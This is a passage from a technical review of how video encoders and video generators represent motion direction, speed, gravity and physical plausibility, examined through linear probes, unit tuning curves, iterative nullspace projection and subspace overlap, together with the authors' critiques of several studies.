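R² on CLEVRER was low, ranging from roughly 0.1 to 0.35 depending on the object, the layer and the encoder, so even the better probes left about two thirds of the variance unexplained. The scores still rose at a similar depth to those on the Kubric clips, in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2 Giant. This is some evidence that the depth of the rise carries over to busier scenes, but the low scores give little support to the claim that a linear probe can accurately read each object's velocity from these encoders.

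Part of the shortfall may come from the readout. To predict the velocity of one red metal cube from an average over a whole scene, a probe must separate the cube's contribution from those of the other objects. Position may also account for some of the score the probes do achieve. On the Kubric clips, a ball's average position alone could give an R² of 0.42 for $v_x$, which is more than the best CLEVRER probes achieved for velocity. However, position alone wouldn't obviously explain why the scores rise where they do.

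### How early is motion direction readable?

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a workshop study of V-JEPA 2 Large, reports that motion direction is readable much earlier than in the Kubric experiments, which used the same encoder and almost the same number of clips and directions. On 400 synthetic clips with eight motion directions, a probe picked the right direction 96% of the time at layer 4, about a sixth of the way into the network, and 100% by layer 7. The study also intervened on the activations at layer 7, which bears on whether the network uses the information.

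One difference is the scoring method. Picking one of eight directions is easier than predicting the sine and cosine of an angle. The directions are 45 degrees apart, so the choice is still correct with an error of up to 22 degrees, and the length of the predicted vector doesn't matter. If a layer held exactly $v_x$ and $v_y$, R² would stop at 0.80 only because the predicted vectors had the wrong length. They would still point the right way, so the choice among eight would always be correct.

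How far this goes depends on what kind of errors the probe makes. If the errors are random scatter, equally large in every direction, the same R² of 0.80 corresponds to only about 72% correct choices:

| R² for sine and cosine | Correct choices among eight, if errors are random scatter | Correct choices among eight, if only the length is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 60% | 100% |
| 0.80 | about 72% | 100% |
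| 0.90 | about 90% | 100% |

A probe with randomly scattered errors would need an R² of about 0.93 to reach 96%. The difference in scoring could therefore explain all of the disagreement or very little of it. Computing both scores for the same probe and clips would show how much it explains.

The depth at which direction becomes readable also depends on how the probe combines tokens. When Joseph and colleagues fit probes to single patches, direction readability jumps between layers 7 and 8. With a pooled readout, the score is already moderate in earlier layers and climbs more gradually, because the average combines many weak local signals. A pooled probe would therefore detect direction earlier than a single-patch probe in the same network. A probe with a separate weight for every token could detect it even earlier, since it can calculate displacement from tokens that record only the ball's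 position.

Another of their experiments shows that direction information is present even in the earliest layers. They fitted a direction probe, removed its axes from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until the score was close to chance. At layer 0 they could fit 15 probes in a row. The early layers therefore contain a good deal of direction information, and the two studies differ over the depth at which it becomes easy to read.

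The third possible explanation is that an object's starting position in the videos predicts its direction. An animator who wants an object to stay in view will tend to start it on the left if it is going to move right. A probe can then infer direction from a single frame and score well at any layer that preserves position. The Kubric clips avoid this shortcut because the start positions come from the same square for every direction. The shortcut could contribute to the 96% if start position correlates with direction in the workshop study's clips. A simple check would be to train a probe on the first frame alone.

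Scoring and pooling have the most support of the three explanations, since both predict that a probe should find direction before the zone even on the Kubric clips. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the abstract of the ICML version of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, that motion direction "emerges only at the Physics Emergence Zone". Joseph and colleagues published that version in July 2026 without changing the February preprint's claims about the depth at which speed, acceleration and direction emerge. The abstract now specifies that physical variables become *linearly* accessible in the zone, and it drops the sentence about the decline towards the output.

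The new abstract also gives more prominence to a comparison with the primate brain. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to motion in a small part of the visual field, and a later area, MT, combines their signals over larger regions. The comparison fits the weaker claim quite well, because the brain also has local direction signals before the stage at which direction becomes available for the whole scene.

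### Depth profiles from other studies

Esmati and colleagues reproduced the rise at intermediate depth for V-JEPA 2 Large with their own protocol for plausibility judgments. Other researchers have looked at different quantities. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) probes all 24 layers of V-JEPA 2 Large for the actions of a simulated robot. Musa, Forghani and colleagues, in *What, Where, and How*, probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for the motion of the camera. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics*, measured plausibility at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of several encoders, using IntPhys 2 and a set of closely matched videos called Minimal Video Pairs. The best scores came at quite different depths:

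| Study | Encoder | What the probe predicts | Depth of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 Giant | motion direction, plausibility (IntPhys) | shortly after one third |
| *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* | V-JEPA 2 Large | robot actions | about two thirds |
| Musa and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | camera motion | 60–70% |
| Punzo and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 Giant | plausibility (IntPhys 2), small neural network as probe | 75% |
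| Punzo and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 Giant | plausibility (Minimal Video Pairs), small neural network as probe | 100% |

A score can jump one third of the way through the encoder and then keep improving slowly, so a late peak is compatible with an early rise. But the robot profile has no obvious jump. R² is 0.19 at the first layer and 0.32 at the second, and it climbs through the early and middle layers to a plateau, with a maximum of 0.52 at block 15. It then falls, and partly recovers to 0.43 at the last layer. A robot's action involves more than direction of motion, so we have no strong reason to expect the same curve. Still, the profile shows that a motion-related quantity can become readable in V-JEPA 2 without a sharp transition.

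The results on IntPhys 2 are consistent with a rise somewhere after the first quarter of the network. Its videos come in sets of four, and Punzo and colleagues counted a set as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this about 17% of the time. V-JEPA 2 Giant scored 16%, about chance, at a quarter of its depth and 54% at three quarters. The study tested only four depths per network, so it can't establish whether the change came at one third or later, and Punzo and colleagues caution that their profiles identify broad regions rather than exact points. Hristov and colleagues extracted features from V-JEPA 2 at five depths and also chose a later block for physics on IntPhys 2 (block 30) than for appearance (block 20).

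Scrambling the frames lowered the V-JEPA 2 probe's score on IntPhys 2 from 57% to 24%, not far above chance. Most of the information the probe used therefore depended on frame order, as one would expect if judging plausibility and detecting shuffled frames depend on the same middle layers. The result does not hold for every encoder, since scrambling the frames made no difference to a linear probe on V-JEPA 2.1.

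Punzo and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a decline towards the output. They used three kinds of probe on the two benchmarks, and in five of the six combinations, including both with a linear probe, V-JEPA 2 Giant did best at the last of its 40 layers. VideoMAE-v2 Giant mostly did best in the middle, in line with the Kubric results. So the decline in V-JEPA 2 may be specific to the synthetic balls and the original IntPhys films, whose scenes are much simpler than those of IntPhys 2.

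Musa and colleagues report the sharpest contrast on plausibility, with probes of both V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 staying near chance on intuitive physics. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, their probes scored above 90 for camera motion and above 60 for unusual events. Joseph also co-authored this study, and the same model families reached 85–95% on IntPhys, so the difference most likely lies in the test videos or the probes. A high plausibility score at one third of the depth on one set of videos may not carry over to other tests of the same principles.

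## The form in which encoders store motion direction and speed

Two layers with the same probe score can store motion direction in very different ways. One might hold the sine and cosine of the angle along a single pair of axes. The other might use hundreds of units that each respond most to one direction, so that only the whole group specifies the angle. Joseph and colleagues looked at how individual units in V-JEPA 2 Large respond to motion and how many axes a probe can read it from. They conclude that direction has a ring-shaped code spread over tens of dimensions, and that plausibility judgments do not reuse this code. The evidence for the ring is fairly good, but the evidence for the number of dimensions and against reuse is much weaker.

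### Units tuned to motion direction

A unit here is one of the numbers that a layer's MLP step computes. For each unit, at each patch and time step, Joseph and colleagues fitted the curve

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta,$$

where $y$ is the unit's activation and $\theta$ the ball's motion direction. The curve has one smooth hump around the circle. Its peak is the unit's preferred direction, $\mathrm{atan2}(\beta_{\sin}, \beta_{\cos})$, and the height of the peak above the average is $\sqrt{\beta_{\cos}^2 + \beta_{\sin}^2}$. A unit with $\beta_0 = 0.5$, $\beta_{\cos} = 0.3$ and $\beta_{\sin} = 0.4$, for example, responds most strongly at 53 degrees, with an activation of 1, and falls to 0 for a ball going the opposite way. The strength of the tuning is the share of the unit's variance that the curve predicts on held-out clips.

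At layer 8, around the depth where motion direction becomes readable, most units were strongly tuned to direction, and their preferred directions covered the full circle. Plotting each unit at $(\beta_{\cos}, \beta_{\sin})$ gives a ring. At layer 0, the tuning was disorganised.

Fitting each patch separately creates a possible confound, because a ball's position is correlated with its direction. Late in a clip, a patch on the right edge contains a ball only if the ball rolled right. A unit that only detects balls would therefore appear tuned to rightward motion at that patch and to upward motion at a patch near the top. Since the summary plots combine all positions, the preferred directions of such units could cover the full circle even if none of the units were sensitive to motion. The contrast with layer 0 makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, because early layers surely contain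 information about where the ball is. Checking whether each unit keeps the same preferred direction across patches would settle the question.

### Units tuned to speed

For speed, Joseph and colleagues fitted a parabola:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_r r + \beta_{r^2} r^2.$$

If the parabola opens downwards, its peak at $r^* = -\beta_r / (2\beta_{r^2})$ is the unit's preferred speed. With $\beta_r = 8$ and $\beta_{r^2} = -1$, the preferred speed is 4. The paper found no circular organisation for speed and describes this as a qualitative difference between speed and direction.

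The difference is partly a matter of definition. Speed, unlike direction, does not wrap around, so a ring for speed would be surprising in any network. It is more informative to ask whether different units prefer different speeds or whether most respond more as the ball gets faster. The parabola cannot separate these cases cleanly. If a unit's response rises steadily but levels off a little, its fitted peak falls above the fastest speed in the data. The analysis then moves the peak back to the edge of the range, so the unit appears to prefer the fastest ball.

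### The comparison with the visual cortex

Joseph and colleagues compare the ring with direction-selective cells in the primate brain. *A simpler primate brain* reports that 80–90% of cells in area MT of marmoset monkeys are clearly direction-selective. These cells also matter for perception, since electrically stimulating MT changes the direction in which monkeys see things move, according to *Pattern Motion Processing by MT Neurons*.

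The tuning curves of V-JEPA 2 units and MT cells may differ in shape, and the published fits cannot show that they match. A cosine falls to half its height 90 degrees from the peak. The responses of marmoset MT cells fall to half at about 33 degrees for moving gratings and at slightly wider angles for dots and bars. If a cell's curve is a bell shape of that width, a cosine captures only about 60% of its variation with direction. Fitting a cosine to every unit in V-JEPA 2 gives each one a preferred direction but doesn't measure how narrow its tuning is.

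MT also combines local motions into the motion of a whole pattern, which a clip of one ball cannot test. When two striped gratings slide across each other at an angle, people see a single plaid moving in a third direction. Some MT cells respond to the plaid's direction and others to the directions of the separate gratings, and researchers use this test to distinguish MT from V1. Showing plaids to V-JEPA 2 would show whether its tuned units combine local motions in the same way.

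*The Complex Structure of Receptive Fields in the Middle Temporal Area* (Richert, Albright and Krekelberg, 2013) found that even in MT, nearly half the cells recorded from monkeys didn't fit the model of one preferred direction in one region of space. In many of them, the preferred direction changed with the location of the stimulus.

The weakest part of the comparison with the visual system is the order in which speed and direction appear, while the parallel between local and global motion signals is stronger. Joseph and colleagues suggest that early speed and later direction in the encoder mirror the stages of the visual system. But V1 already contains cells tuned to direction and cells tuned to speed, according to the review of earlier work in *Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores*. Speed tuning in V1 can even be rare, as *Natural motion trajectory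 enhances the coding of speed in primate extrastriate cortex* found only 7 of 87 V1 cells tuned to the speed of stimuli that moved across the visual field.

### Counting axes with repeated probes

A ring of tuned units doesn't by itself require many dimensions. If every unit followed a perfect cosine curve, the activations of the whole group would be

$$h(\theta) = m + u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta,$$

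where $m$, $u$ and $v$ are fixed vectors with one entry per unit. However many units there are, the activations for all directions lie on an ellipse in the plane of $u$ and $v$, which has two dimensions. Narrower tuning would bend the ellipse into further dimensions.

Joseph and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions with the repeated probing that had found direction information at layer 0: fit a probe, remove its axes, and fit another to what is left, until the score is close to chance. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the method, known as iterative nullspace projection, to remove information such as gender from word vectors. Each step removes one axis for speed or plausibility and two for motion direction, because a direction probe has separate weights for the sine and the cosine. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the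 axes of probe $k$, the activations for the next probe are

$$X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)} - X^{(k)} Q_k Q_k^\top .$$

The resulting counts vary considerably because Joseph and colleagues used several stopping rules and sometimes counted probes, sometimes axes:

| Analysis | Quantity | Stop when | Count around layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | motion direction | R² is below 0.3 | about 40–50 probes |
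| Main estimate | plausibility | accuracy is below 55% | about 20 probes |
| Overlap analysis | motion direction | R² is below 0.1, or the mean error exceeds 80 degrees | 136 axes (68 probes) |
| Overlap analysis | speed | R² is below 0.05, or the error exceeds 90% of a random guesser's | 28 axes |
| Overlap analysis | plausibility | accuracy or a ranking score is below 55% | 15 axes |
| Steering, fitted on 240 videos | motion direction | R² is below 0.1 | 25 probes (50 axes) |

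Part of the spread comes from differences in counting. A probe with an R² of 0.2 counts under only one of the two rules, and each direction probe contributes two axes. But the count in the last row is 25, even though it used the same R² threshold and layer as the 68-probe count, so the number of videos and the way they are split evidently matter too.

The counts also change a lot with depth. Joseph and colleagues give a range of 14 to 136 axes for direction across all layers, but their table lists 400 for each of the last four. That repeated figure looks like a limit on how many probes they fitted. If each clip supplied one pooled vector, the data could support at most 391 axes, because 392 vectors can differ from their mean along no more than that. The table also lists one dimension for plausibility in each of the first five layers, where probes could hardly read it. The count therefore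 depends on the signal's strength as well as its arrangement.

For motion direction, the scores of successive probes alternated between higher and lower values instead of declining steadily. The scores for speed showed no such pattern. Joseph and colleagues infer from the alternation that the encoder stores direction in pairs of sine and cosine features. But each step removes both members of a pair, whereas their interpretation would make sense if each step removed only one. Removing an axis cannot add information, so whenever a score rose, the previous probe must have been worse than the best possible one. The alternation may therefore reflect how well each probe was fitted as much as how the encoder stores direction.

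### Why one simple code can yield many axes

Suppose a layer has two activations, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is the quantity of interest and $n$ is unrelated variation of the same size. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Projecting out this axis leaves both activations equal to $s/2 + n$. A second probe can still predict $s$ from these with an R² of 0.20, which is above a threshold of 0.1, so the count is two.

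Now suppose that the layer stores the same information as $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = n$. The first probe has weights (1, 0). Removing its axis leaves only $n$, so the count is one. Only the way $s$ is mixed with $n$ has changed.

One removal is enough only if the probe's weights point in the direction the activations shift when $s$ changes. In the first layout, the activations shift along (1, 0), but the probe also uses $x_2$ to cancel $n$, so its weights point in a different direction. Such correlations are common in the activations of real networks. Redundancy does not necessarily increase the number of removals needed. If ten activations each held $s$ plus independent noise of equal size, the best probe would weight them equally, and removing that one axis would erase $s$ from all ten.

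Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that this dependence on layout holds in general and apply it to the Joseph results in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They built an artificial layer of four numbers, two for the sine and cosine of an angle and two for noise, and followed the published procedure with 4,000 examples. When signal and noise were in separate numbers, the procedure stopped after one probe in all 20 runs. When they mixed the noise into the signal, as in the example above, it accepted an average of 5.75 probes, with a limit of eight. At two axes per probe, that would be more than eleven dimensions in a layer that has only four. This can happen because a new probe's weights may include components along axes that earlier steps already removed.

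In any layer, a linear probe fitted by least squares can predict a target only if the activations covary with it. The sine and cosine of motion direction each have one vector of covariances with the activations, and together these vectors define a plane. Once the component in that plane is removed from the activations, no linear probe can do better than guessing the mean. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves this for categories and extends it to continuous targets under squared error. Removing two axes is therefore always enough to remove all linearly decodable information about motion direction, however many probes can be fitted in sequence.

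In practice the gap between the two methods is large. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT, a language model, by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of repeated probing removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the part-of-speech information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed gender from word vectors with one projection, where repeated probing needed 10 to 15. The projections after the first had much the same effect on the vectors as random ones.

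Removing two axes is enough only if the researcher knows exactly where they are, and 392 videos are too few to locate them precisely among 1,024 dimensions. If the whole signal lies along one axis and the fitted probe is 45 degrees off, removing the probe's axis takes out only half of the signal's variance, and the next probe finds the rest. Jin and colleagues measured this effect with a synthetic signal along one of 1,024 axes. After they removed an estimate of that axis based on 100 examples, a new probe still ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 88% of the time. The figure fell to 57% when they used 8,000 examples for the estimate, and to 50%, which is chance, when they removed the true axis. With a small data set, one would therefore expect a long series of successful probes even if the underlying code were simple.

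The eight motion directions set another limit, because averaging the activations over all clips with the same direction gives only eight points, which span at most seven dimensions. The code could still be more complicated, for instance if the encoder used different axes for direction in different parts of the frame. Neuroscientists distinguish the intrinsic dimension of a code from the number of dimensions it spans in activity space. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) explains that in mice, activity representing head direction falls on a loop with one intrinsic dimension, the angle, but the loop may wind through many dimensions of that space. Tracing such a loop in V-JEPA 2 would require many more directions and videos.

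V-JEPA 2's coordinates are not arbitrary, since its later layers receive the activations in those coordinates and the rescaling steps between layers depend on them. But each later layer applies its own learned weights, which can undo most of the mixing. The fact that many probes succeed therefore doesn't show that the code has many dimensions, or that the network has to process a complicated code. Jin and colleagues accept that the depth at which a quantity becomes readable, the tuning curves and the steering experiments remain evidence about the encoder as it stands.

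In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, plausibility accuracy fell to near chance after two or three probes in the smaller VideoMAE, compared with 15 to 20 in V-JEPA 2 Large. The paper interprets this as a sign that two or three axes dominate. But VideoMAE's first probe was only 70.1% accurate, so it started much closer to chance, and only 216 videos were available to fit 768 dimensions. The difference in counts therefore doesn't show that either encoder represents plausibility more compactly.

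### Do motion and plausibility share axes?

Motion direction and plausibility become readable at about the same depth, so the encoder might use direction to compute plausibility. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the probe axes for direction with those for plausibility. Each set of axes spans a subspace, the many-dimensional counterpart of a plane.

Principal angles describe how two subspaces $A$ and $B$ lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any line in $A$ and any line in $B$. The next is the smallest among lines perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. A floor and a wall meet in a shared line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$. The overlap is the share of $B$ that lies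 within $A$:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A \leftarrow B) = \frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\dim B}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines. For the floor and the wall it is $1 + 0$, so the overlap is one half.

Some overlap arises by chance. The squared components of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and a $k$-dimensional subspace captures on average $k/d$ of the vector's squared length. At layer 8, the direction subspace has 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the chance level is 13.3%. The observed overlap with plausibility was 12.9%.

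| Layer 8 | Overlap by chance | Observed overlap | Mean angle by chance | Observed mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion direction and plausibility | 13.3% | 12.9% | about 69° | 69.1° |
| Speed and plausibility | 2.7% | 3.0% | about 80° | 80.7° |

The chance angles follow from the overlaps, since $\arccos\sqrt{0.133}$ is about 69 degrees. Joseph and colleagues remark that direction lies closer to plausibility than speed does, but one would expect this difference from the sizes of the subspaces alone. In the VideoMAE study, the plausibility axis was at 90.0 degrees to an axis for left–right motion. This is also unremarkable, because the angle between two random axes in 768 dimensions is usually within about 4 degrees of a right angle.

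Joseph and colleagues conclude that the overlap rules out reuse. The test would be quite sensitive if the axes were measured accurately. If one of the 15 plausibility axes lay entirely inside the direction subspace, the overlap would rise to about 19%, while random subspaces of these sizes vary by only about 0.4 percentage points. But if nine tenths of that axis's squared length were noise from fitting, the overlap would be 13.9%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A useful control would be to fit the direction axes twice, on separate halves of the videos, and measure the overlap between the two results. If that were also near chance, the method could not detect sharing. The steering experiments suggest that the direction axes would pass, since a probe fitted on other videos also registered changes along them, but the plausibility axes are more doubtful.

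Overlap between subspaces can exceed chance even when activations are high-dimensional. Hristov and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 Giant's activations on matched possible and impossible videos from IntPhys 2. At the last layer, about 6% of the change between the two versions lay in a subspace for changes in appearance, compared with 0.28% for random subspaces. They used differences between the activations themselves, which avoids a problem with probe weights.

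The tilt that inflates the probe counts also causes this problem. In the layer with $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, the weights (1, −1) give $s$ and the weights (1, 1) give $s + 2n$. These weight vectors are perpendicular, but the quantities they give have a correlation of 0.45. Neuroscientists correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes this correction, which recovers the pattern that goes with each quantity. Comparing such patterns in V-JEPA 2 would be more informative than comparing the weights.

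The chance level is also questionable because it treats all 1,024 axes alike, while real activations vary far more along some than others. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* instead compares its subspaces with 10,000 random ones drawn to match the covariance of the recordings. Doing the same for V-JEPA 2 would probably raise the chance level. The observed overlap might then fall below chance, which would strengthen the case that the two sets of axes are separate.

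A model could still use motion direction to judge plausibility even if the two lie on separate axes. A ball rolling left is as possible as one rolling right, so direction alone doesn't determine plausibility. Plausibility depends on whether the direction fits the rest of the clip, for instance whether a ball emerges from behind a screen on the side it was heading for. A physics simulator that stored direction explicitly and checked each frame against it would have to store the result in a different variable. Probes fitted to that simulator would find perpendicular axes for direction and plausibility, even though its plausibility judgment depended entirely on direction.

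In a monkey's motor cortex, the activity that prepares a reach and the activity during the reach occupy perpendicular subspaces. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* reproduces this in a model where the only purpose of preparation is to set up the movement.

Linear axes also capture only part of the plausibility information. Punzo and colleagues found that, on Minimal Video Pairs, linear probes of the V-JEPA models judged 43–48% of pairs consistently, while small neural networks reached 72–88% and probes that could also combine time steps exceeded 93%. Measuring the overlap of linear axes would miss any link between the remaining information and motion. The measurement therefore supports only the conclusion that the linear plausibility probe does not read the same axes as the direction probe. To test whether the network reuses direction information to compute plausibility,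 researchers would have to remove that information at one layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether plausibility can still be read from later layers.

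## How video generators build up motion variables while removing noise

A video generator has separate activations for every noise level, so researchers have to search across both layers and noise levels. Kneifl and colleagues sampled eleven of each generator's layers, or blocks, at six noise levels, which makes 66 probes for every quantity and model.

Comparing layers shows how much computation a quantity needs within one pass through the network. We can also compare noise levels to learn how much of the video must be visible in the input. Because generation runs from pure noise to a clean latent, the results across noise levels also give some idea of when an object's path is determined.

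Researchers don't know the exact speed or gravity in a video that a model generates, so they can't just record activations during generation. Ghorbani could do this with generators of human movement because they output joint positions, from which the physics can be calculated. For video, researchers start from a clip with known physics and make noisy versions of it in one of two ways.

### Adding noise

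Kneifl and colleagues mix the clean latent with random noise and run the transformer once on the result. The model also receives the clean first frame of the clip and an empty text prompt. With a weight of $\sigma$ for the noise and $1-\sigma$ for the clean latent, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

| Noise level | Weight of the noise, $\sigma$ | Strength of the signal relative to the noise |
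|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| −20 dB | 0.909 | 0.1 |
| −8 dB | 0.715 | 0.4 |
| 0 dB | 0.500 | 1 |
| +8 dB | 0.285 | 2.5 |
| +16 dB | 0.137 | 6.3 |

We can compare different models by their signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, but not by the number of denoising steps, because models can have very different ratios at the same point in the process. For example, after 20% of the steps, one of Ghorbani's two movement generators had a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.10 and the other had 0.002.

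### Running the sampler backward

Esmati and colleagues instead look for the noise from which the model itself would have generated the clip. Let $t$ run from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise, and let $v$ be the direction towards the clean latent that the network predicts. One step of generation, of size $\Delta$, is

$$z_t = z_{t+\Delta} + \Delta\, v(z_{t+\Delta},\, t+\Delta).$$

To go backward, one solves for the noisier latent:

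$$z_{t+\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v(z_{t+\Delta},\, t+\Delta).$$

The unknown $z_{t+\Delta}$ is now on both sides, and on the right it is inside the network. An exact solution would need many network passes per step. Esmati and colleagues therefore evaluate the network at the latent they already have:

$$z_{t+\Delta} \approx z_t - \Delta\, v(z_t,\, t).$$

This takes one pass per step and is accurate if $v$ changes little between neighbouring steps. Suppose the latent is a single number and $v(z,t) = -z$. A generation step of size 0.1 takes 1 to 0.9. The exact backward step returns to 1, and the approximation gives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. With two steps of 0.05 instead, the approximation ends at about 0.995, so halving the step size halves the error.

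Esmati and colleagues prove that, in general, the total error shrinks in proportion to the step size. Their bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with how sharply $v$ responds to changes in the latent. The bound therefore guarantees that smaller steps help, but not that the error is small at the 100 steps they normally use.

A probe's success at a high noise level means something different under each method. Added noise destroys information, and at −40 dB only a faint trace of the ball is left. The endpoint of a backward run also looks like noise, but it loses very little information. Generating from it recovers the original video up to minor artifacts, so it must still determine how fast the ball rolls. As Ghorbani points out, activations from a backward run depend only on the clean latent and the prompt, with no independent noise. A probe that succeeds near the noisy end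 of a backward run may therefore be reading something that the input still contains in full.

### Does it matter how closely a backward run follows the model's path?

Esmati and colleagues varied the number of backward steps in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan and fitted plausibility probes to the activations. The probes were right 82% of the time with 100 steps and nearly as often with 40, but only 57% of the time with 20, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The noise recovered in the 20-step run could still be used to regenerate the video faithfully, with only a mild loss of quality.

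Esmati and colleagues then repeated the 20-step run with Heun's method, which makes a trial step and averages the predicted directions at its two ends. This method follows the path more accurately, and it recovered part of the lost probe accuracy. They conclude that the physical signal depends on the exact path along which the model moves a latent from noise to video.

The experiment shows that a backward run can reconstruct a clip well without producing useful activations. The claim about the exact path goes further than the evidence. A latent with added noise is generally not on the sampler's path for that clip either, yet Kneifl and colleagues read speed from Wan almost perfectly this way. Another possible explanation is that the network needs inputs like those it was trained on. Adding noise produces such inputs by construction, and a backward run with small steps should come close. Large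 steps may produce latents that match neither the training inputs nor the model's own path.

The two studies also differ in model size and in what the probes predict, so comparing them can't show which of these explanations is right. Recording activations for the same clips both ways and fitting the same probes would be a fairer test.

### Readability at equal signal and noise

Kneifl and colleagues probed Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). Their baseline, the input probe, reads the noised latent and the clean first frame. The table gives R² for object-region readouts at 0 dB, averaged over ten blocks, with the margin over the input probe in brackets.

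| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Motion direction, x component | 0.99 (+0.07) | 0.99 (+0.25) | 0.87 (−0.01) |
| Motion direction, y component | 0.99 (+0.20) | 0.98 (+0.42) | 0.90 (0.00) |
| Total momentum | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
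| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |
| Approach angle | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |

The approach angle is the angle between the paths of two balls before they collide. Wan's margin for it is larger than its score because the input probe's R² was −0.05, slightly worse than guessing the mean. The effect is much bigger for one component of a projectile's changing direction, where Wan scored 0.49 with a margin of 1.58, which means the input probe scored −1.09. A large margin can therefore come from a very bad input probe as well as a good probe on the activations.

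At this noise level, probes read motion direction and total momentum no better from Open-Sora's activations than from the input to its transformer. This is true even though the direction scores from the activations are fairly high, at 0.87 and 0.90.

The input probe covers the same tokens as the activation probe but uses far fewer features. Averaging Wan's input gives 32 features per clip, 16 from the noised latent and 16 from the first frame, while averaging its activations gives several thousand. The extra features can help a linear probe even if the network has learned nothing about motion. Running the same clips through a copy of the transformer with random weights would show how much of the activation probe's advantage comes from training.

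### What the clean latent already makes readable

As the noise decreases, the quantities split into two groups. For the speed and direction of a rolling ball, the input probe improves and the margin over it shrinks. The latent combines several video frames, so it can represent motion by itself. Total momentum seems to belong to this group too, although less clearly. At 0 dB, the input probe already reaches an R² of 0.50 for Wan and 0.59 for Open-Sora, but only 0.22 for CogVideoX.

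Gravity, launch angle and approach angle behave differently. For gravity and launch angle, the activations stay 0.40 to 0.69 ahead in all three models, even at +16 dB, the cleanest input in the study. For approach angle, the margin at that level is 0.47 in Wan and 0.30 in CogVideoX, but Open-Sora doesn't recover the angle at all.

The averaging in the readout probably explains much of the difficulty with gravity. Suppose each part of the latent recorded the ball's velocity at one moment. One ball starts upward at 0.27 m/s under gravity of 0.16 m/s², and another at 0.34 m/s under 0.20 m/s². Both return to their starting height just as the 3.4-second clip ends, so both have an average vertical velocity of zero. A probe on that average could not tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires comparing velocities at different times, which the transformer can do through attention before the averaging.

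Another difficulty with approach angle is that turning a collision scene by 180 degrees reverses both balls' velocities but leaves the angle between their paths unchanged. A linear probe on the exact velocities would therefore have an R² of 0, for the same reason as with speed. Wan's score of 0.54 suggests that its transformer computes some nonlinear relation between the two motions.

The clean latent must contain all of these motion variables in some form, because the autoencoder can turn it back into the video. The transformer makes them easier to read, but that doesn't settle whether this amounts to hidden knowledge.

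### Position and velocity in simple animations

Esmati and colleagues also tested numerical variables, using two-dimensional animations of a ball on a parabolic path. They ran the sampler backward to the halfway noise level and fitted a linear probe at every block. The simulator behind the clips also has settings for the ball's mass and size, but the published results cover only initial position and initial velocity:

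| Generator | Initial position, R² at the best block | Initial velocity, R² at the best block |
|---|---|---|
| Wan (1.3B) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| CogVideoX (2B) | 1.00 | at least 0.99 |
| LTX (2B) | 1.00 | at least 0.99 |

The encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-Large did about as well, which shows that training a network to generate video doesn't make it worse at preserving these variables. Measuring what the transformer added would require a probe on the clean latent. The results of Kneifl and colleagues suggest that such a probe might already do well on velocity.

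Velocity is also easy to infer from position in clips like these. If gravity is the same throughout, the distance the ball covers in a clip of fixed length depends only on its launch velocity, so a representation of the ball's position at different times would be enough for a high score.

Esmati and colleagues suggest that Wan scored lower because its activations are narrower, with 1,536 numbers per token against 1,920 and 2,048 in the other two models. They think a narrow network has to prioritise the coarse structure of a scene, which would also explain why Wan did best on plausibility. They call the trend only suggestive because the three models differ in many other ways. A simpler possibility is that probes perform better with more inputs.

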